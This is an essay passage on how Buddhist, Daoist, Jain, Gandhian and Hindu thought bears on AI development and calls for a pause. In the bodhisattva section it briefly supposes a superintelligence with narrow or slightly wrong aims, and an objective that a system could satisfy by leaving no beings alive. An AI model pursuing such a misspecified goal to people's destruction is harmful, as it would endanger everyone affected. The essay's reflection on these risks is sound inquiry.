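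Hershock therefore thinks that making AI do what its users want would not be enough. In Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025), he calls alignment with human interests "the worst thing possible", pointing to war, hunger and domestic violence, and adds that people have "some work to do first". He wants developers to retool their systems to encourage concentration and support human skills instead of replacing them, which means building with different motives. He doesn't conclude that powerful AI should wait until people are no longer greedy or violent, although "first", taken literally, would imply that. Such a wait would be longer than any pause anyone has proposed.

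Hershock's remark about alignment goes too far. Even if people became wiser, a system that nobody could align with human interests would be no safer, and people would still need a way to make AI do what they intended. A pause in training larger models would also do little about his main concern, because existing services already compete for attention. His comparison with climate change better supports a pause. People burned fossil fuels on an industrial scale for nearly a century before anyone recognised that this might alter the climate, whereas he expects the risks of AI to become real within one or two decades.

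### Forall's monastery

Soryu Forall, an ordained Zen monk, founded the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) in rural Vermont. According to Simonsen in *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall*, he teaches that the first step in ethics is to prevent the destruction of life on Earth. In The Soul of AI's podcast episode *Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom*, he warned of a compulsion to summon a digital superintelligence "at all costs", which he sees as part of a fanatical new religion of data.

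Forall sounds like Yudkowsky here, but rather than simply telling people to refrain, his academy tries to develop the wisdom and power needed to create AI that cares for all life. *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* describes the aim as producing saints who can grasp the risk of extinction. The reasoning is that nobody wants the AI race to end in extinction, yet nobody involved seems able to choose otherwise. A few saints in Vermont wouldn't change that unless they influenced the AI companies or built a powerful system themselves, and if they built one, outsiders would have to trust them.

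Good intentions are a poor substitute for checks on power, even in a monastery. In *The high control dynamics at MAPLE*, Kyle, a former resident who says he gained a great deal there, alleges that Forall has the final say on all significant decisions. He also claims that MAPLE's goals include a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery". This is mainly one man's account, though he says he has talked with dozens of other former residents. MAPLE has published a reply, and a current resident disputed Kyle's description of Forall's ideas about AI in the comments on his letter.

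### Could an AI take the bodhisattva vow?

In Mahayana Buddhism, the form most common in East Asia and Tibet, a bodhisattva is someone who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all living beings. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, propose this vow as a design principle for artificial intelligence. They begin with three definitions:

- Stress is the gap between how things are for a being and how they would best be. They suggest the word as a translation of *duhkha*, which others usually render as "suffering".
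- Care is concern for relieving stress.
- Intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and find ways to relieve it.

They then compare minds by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can work for goals beyond their own deaths. Someone who takes the bodhisattva vow cares, at least in principle, about every being everywhere and for all time. If what an agent can care about largely determines its intelligence, the vow makes unlimited intelligence possible.

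Doctor and colleagues test this by imagining a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure. They argue that his ambition is smaller than a bodhisattva's, though it sounds just as large, because one person's wants are limited and fairly predictable, while a bodhisattva has to understand the needs of every other being. They make a similar argument about Mara, the Buddhist tempter, who wants to keep everyone from awakening. Mara needs less intelligence than a bodhisattva, they reason, because he only has to preserve things as they are.

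This is comforting but not very convincing. To stop every being from awakening, Mara would have to follow all of them as closely as a bodhisattva does. A tyrant with narrow desires could also be extremely good at satisfying them, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear a superintelligence with just such narrow or slightly wrong aims.

The vow is also hard to turn into something a machine can aim at. Suppose a developer measured total stress as

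S = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)

where aᵢ is how well being *i* is doing now and bᵢ is how well it could be doing. S falls to zero if every being flourishes, but it also falls to zero if no beings are left. The vow plainly means the first, because a bodhisattva wants others to flourish, but the number does not distinguish the two. (This formula is an illustration and does not come from Doctor and his co-authors.) They concede that a human who takes the vow goes on thinking much as before. A model trained to recite it might likewise behave no differently.

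Their proposal is the clearest Buddhist argument for building with different motives. The opposition from other Buddhists is mild. Chris Scammell, who worked at an AI safety company and co-founded the Buddhism and AI Initiative, told Religion News Service he was unsure that building and enlightening a superintelligence was the way to a better future. He would rather help many people understand the problem.

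### Does meditation make developers more cautious?

Meditation is common in Silicon Valley, but nobody has shown that this inner discipline restrains AI developers. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *Why Buddhism and AI?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman meditates and that, by some accounts, more than 20% of Anthropic's staff have attended retreats run by one meditation company. OpenAI and Anthropic are still two of the fastest developers in the world. They are also the two that have paused some of their work, so meditation might have helped a little.

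Traditional Buddhist teachers wouldn't expect much from meditation alone. Hershock writes in Buddhistdoor Global's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology* that attention, wisdom and moral clarity reinforce one another in Buddhist training. Without wisdom and moral clarity, a calm mind can serve almost any purpose. In *Zen at War* (1997), the historian Brian Victoria, himself a Zen priest, documented how leading Japanese Zen teachers supported their country's wars in the first half of the twentieth century and recommended Zen training to soldiers. An engineer could similarly use meditation to work longer hours on a model that ought to worry him.

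### Have Buddhists asked for a pause?

Juewei Shi, a nun who once developed AI for Singapore's government, told Religion News Service, "We in Buddhism really believe in the pause." By "the pause" she meant the habit of standing still to watch what is happening instead of getting swept along, and she did not propose a policy. She also pointed out that Buddhists have no central body like the Vatican to speak for them.

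No major Buddhist organisation appears to have called for a halt to training. For *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI*, the Buddhism & AI Initiative interviewed teachers, monastics, researchers and technologists. Nearly all were concerned, and many thought companies were developing AI too fast, but everyone accepted that it "isn't going away". The initiative admits that it heard mostly from English speakers already interested in technology, so the interviews reveal little about what the hundreds of millions of Buddhists in Asia think. In June 2026, the initiative published *Our Section of the Wall*, which welcomed the pope's encyclical and urged Buddhists to engage with AI rather than look away.

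In October 2026, a few weeks after the Chinese government rejected a slowdown, Qiu Shuang, a vice-president of the Buddhist Association of China, said AI development must respect life, justice and human dignity, according to Report's *Buddhist Association of China calls for human dignity* (2026). He set no limit on its speed. Travagnin (2026) observed in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that most Buddhists so far have used AI without trying to shape it.

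### Daoism and acting without forcing

The *Daodejing*, a short Chinese classic that took shape by about the third century BCE, recommends *wu wei*. The term literally means "not acting", but Daoists generally use it to mean acting without forcing things, following how they already tend to go. A good swimmer, for example, works with the current.

One could use *wu wei* to argue that governments should leave AI companies alone, or that the companies are themselves forcing things by using large amounts of money and staff to bring about something that would otherwise come slowly or not at all. Chapter 57 of the *Daodejing* supports both arguments. It warns that people grow poorer as prohibitions multiply, and that the state falls into confusion as people acquire more sharp tools.

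Two other chapters support the case for restraint more strongly. Chapter 44 says that people who know when to stop will avoid danger. Chapter 64 advises dealing with a problem before it appears, since a great tree grows from a tiny shoot. On that advice, governments should prevent a dangerous AI before it is trained, when little force is needed. Bombing a data centre afterwards would go strongly against *wu wei*.

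Chapter 80 of the Daodejing describes an ideal country that is small and has few people. They have tools that could do the work of ten or a hundred men but don't use them. They don't ride in their boats and carriages or display their weapons. They can hear the next country's roosters and dogs, yet grow old and die without visiting it.

The people keep their tools but leave them unused, so the chapter does not reject technology outright. Some commentators take the tools to be military equipment, which would make the chapter a plea for peace. Applied to AI, the country resembles a company that has trained a powerful model and leaves it on the shelf, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This restraint is fragile because anyone can take the model off the shelf again. It also depends on neighbours being equally content, which the United States and China are not. It is also unclear whether the people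 chose this life, since the book addresses rulers and elsewhere advises them to keep their subjects from knowing or wanting too much.

#### The gardener and the machine heart

The *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, contains the best-known refusal of a machine in Chinese literature. Zigong, a student of Confucius, meets an old man who waters his vegetables by climbing down into a well and carrying up water in a jar. Zigong recommends a well sweep, a weighted pole that would let the man water a hundred plots a day with little effort. The gardener says he knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher told him that people who have machines develop machine business, and people with machine business develop a machine heart.

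The gardener recommends against using the device because of what it would do to his own mind. The word for "machine", *ji*, originally meant the trigger of a crossbow, and a "machine heart" came to mean a scheming one. He fears becoming someone who looks at everything, including other people, for what he can get out of it. A company could build a perfectly safe AI and still have employees and customers who think this way.

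Zigong is deeply impressed, but when he tells Confucius about the meeting, Confucius replies that the old man knows one thing and not a second, and looks after what is inside him but not what is outside. Guo Xiang, whose third-century commentary became the standard one, took this as a real criticism. He thought the gardener was only imitating the ancient simplicity he admired, and that a true sage could live in the present world without losing that simplicity.

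Other stories in the *Zhuangzi* praise people who use tools skillfully. Cook Ding carves oxen by following the natural gaps between the joints, so his knife is still sharp after 19 years. The woodcarver Qing fasts before he makes a bell stand. After three days he no longer thinks about payment, and after five he no longer thinks about praise or blame. He goes into the forest to look for the right tree only after the fast. Qing's fast would suit an AI laboratory better than the gardener's refusal, because Qing pauses in order to build well. A company racing for investment and market share would not meet his standard, because it would still be focused on payment.

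#### Chinese philosophers on AI

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, discusses Cook Ding in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016). He argues that technology has no single universal path, because cultures have fitted tools into different ideas of the cosmos and morality. He wants more kinds of technology, so his view supports resisting a race in which everyone builds the same thing, but not stopping building.

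Bing Song, who edited a 2021 collection of Chinese philosophers' essays on AI, has suggested that Chinese thinkers are often less panicked about AI than Western ones because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions treat change as normal and don't place humans above the rest of nature. That may be true of some philosophers, but others are worried. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the decisive danger is a machine that could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them, and he has looked for ways to build a limit into it. He Huaihong, an ethicist at Peking University, has argued for keeping machines specialised, small and away from violence, which would rule out most frontier AI. Neither philosopher bases his argument mainly on Daoist texts.

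### Non-violence and non-possession in Jainism

Jains, whose teacher Mahavira lived at about the same time as the Buddha, take non-harming further than almost anyone. Some Jain monks and nuns sweep the ground as they walk to avoid treading on insects. Jains also give more weight than Buddhists to an act's effects. One Jain scripture mocks the Buddhist emphasis on intention by claiming that, under Buddhist rules, a man would be innocent if he roasted a baby on a spit thinking it was a gourd.

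That is unfair to Buddhists, who condemn delusion too, but the point matters for AI because a superintelligence could kill people even if its developers meant well. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, a text that the main Jain sects share, defines violence as taking life through passion or carelessness. A developer who skipped safety tests to beat a rival would be acting from both.

Lay Jains follow milder rules than monks. Traditional lists name 15 trades they should avoid, including selling poison and running mills or presses, which crush small creatures. So Jain teaching sometimes discourages operating a machine because of the harm it does. Under another Jain vow, non-possession, monks own nothing, while lay people can set a limit on their property and stop acquiring once they reach it. A company could similarly set a limit on compute or capability before it was tempted to go further. But its rivals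 would then overtake it, whereas a lay Jain takes the vow voluntarily and can keep it whatever the neighbours own. No leading Jain body seems to have taken a position on an AI pause.

### Gandhi on machinery

Mohandas Gandhi, who led India's campaign for independence, was a Hindu with close Jain friends. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909) he called machinery "a great sin" and said he could not recall one good thing about it. He blamed Manchester's cloth mills for nearly wiping out Indian handicraft, and wrote that workers in the mills of Bombay had become slaves. He thought railways spread plague and made famine worse by carrying grain to wherever it sold for the highest price.

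By 1924 Gandhi had softened his view. He told an interviewer that he objected to "the craze for machinery, not machinery as such", and that even a spinning wheel is a machine. He admired the Singer sewing machine, which he believed its inventor had made out of love for his wife, to spare her tedious work. He accepted that factories would have to make sewing machines, as long as the state owned or controlled the factories and the workers had decent conditions. Ideally he would have done without machines, but he expected them to remain because he thought they were as unavoidable as the body.

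Gandhi's early view therefore implies not building, while his later view implies building for different reasons and under different owners. His later test is whose work a machine replaces and who gains. A tool that helped a village nurse diagnose tuberculosis would probably pass. A system that a few companies built to replace most office workers would fail even if it were perfectly safe, and a six-month pause would not change that.

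B. R. Ambedkar, born into a caste treated as untouchable, later oversaw the drafting of India's constitution. He thought Gandhi was badly wrong. In 1945 he argued that only machinery could give ordinary people the leisure to live as more than beasts of burden. He thought the simple life appealed mainly to people who didn't have to do the work. Supporters of an AI pause face a similar complaint from poor countries, where delaying a medicine or teaching tool may do the most harm.

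Gandhi accepted boycotts, strikes, lawbreaking and fasting, but not attacks, so his methods would rule out enforcing a halt with the airstrikes Yudkowsky would allow. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices to demand that the company stop. Anthropic did not stop, and Gandhi himself thought a fast could move only people who already cared about the person fasting. A mass refusal to work by the engineers who build the models would be closer to Gandhi's approach, since he believed that unjust power depends on the cooperation of those under it.

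### The Bhagavad Gita against withdrawal

In the *Bhagavad Gita*, one of the most widely read Hindu scriptures, the warrior Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army, lays down his bow and says he would rather beg for a living than kill them. His charioteer Krishna, who is God in human form, tells him to fight. Krishna teaches that people have a right to act but not to the fruits of their actions, and that they should not become attached to inaction. He adds that someone who sits still while dwelling on what he desires is deceiving himself.

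This counts against an engineer who resigns only to avoid personal guilt, and against a country that stops its own work and ignores everyone else's. It doesn't show that the engineer should keep building. Krishna tells Arjuna to do his own duty as a warrior, but we can't tell from the poem whether an AI researcher's duty is to finish the model or to protect people from it.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, read the *Gita* in Sanskrit. The historian James Hijiya argued in 2000 that the poem helped Oppenheimer see building the bomb as his duty as a scientist and its use as a matter for statesmen. An AI developer could reason the same way and leave the consequences to the government. But Krishna also condemns action begun in delusion, without regard for the consequences, the harm to others or one's own ability. Giving up attachment to the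 fruits of action means not acting for personal reward, and a person can do that while thinking carefully about who might get hurt.

Gandhi read the battle in the *Gita* as an allegory of the struggle inside each person and thought that nobody free of selfish desire would kill. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, another independence leader, read the *Gita* as a call to vigorous action in the world, which could include violence. Both thought it required people to work without selfishness, so it supports changing one's motives and practicing inner discipline much more clearly than it supports stopping work.

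Recent Hindu comment on AI also tends to favor guiding the technology over stopping it. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece from ABP Live, quotes the Gayatri Mantra, a prayer for guidance of the intellect, and argues that wisdom should direct science, not reject it. It calls for an international council of faiths and for rival countries to cooperate against catastrophic risks "without obstructing innovation". Bawa Jain's *An Open Letter for the Future of AI*, addressed to all faiths, explicitly says it is not a call to stop progress. Buddhist and Hindu leaders also endorsed ethical development when they signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics at Hiroshima in 2024, according to The Boston Pilot's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*.

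Kailash Satyarthi, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against child labour, comes closest to asking anyone to stop work. In *Moral compass*, he wants companies to send AI engineers out of their laboratories for a month to meet children who work in mines and families who have fled wars, though training runs could continue while they were away. He argues from compassion, without citing scripture, and hopes the engineers will come back and build differently.
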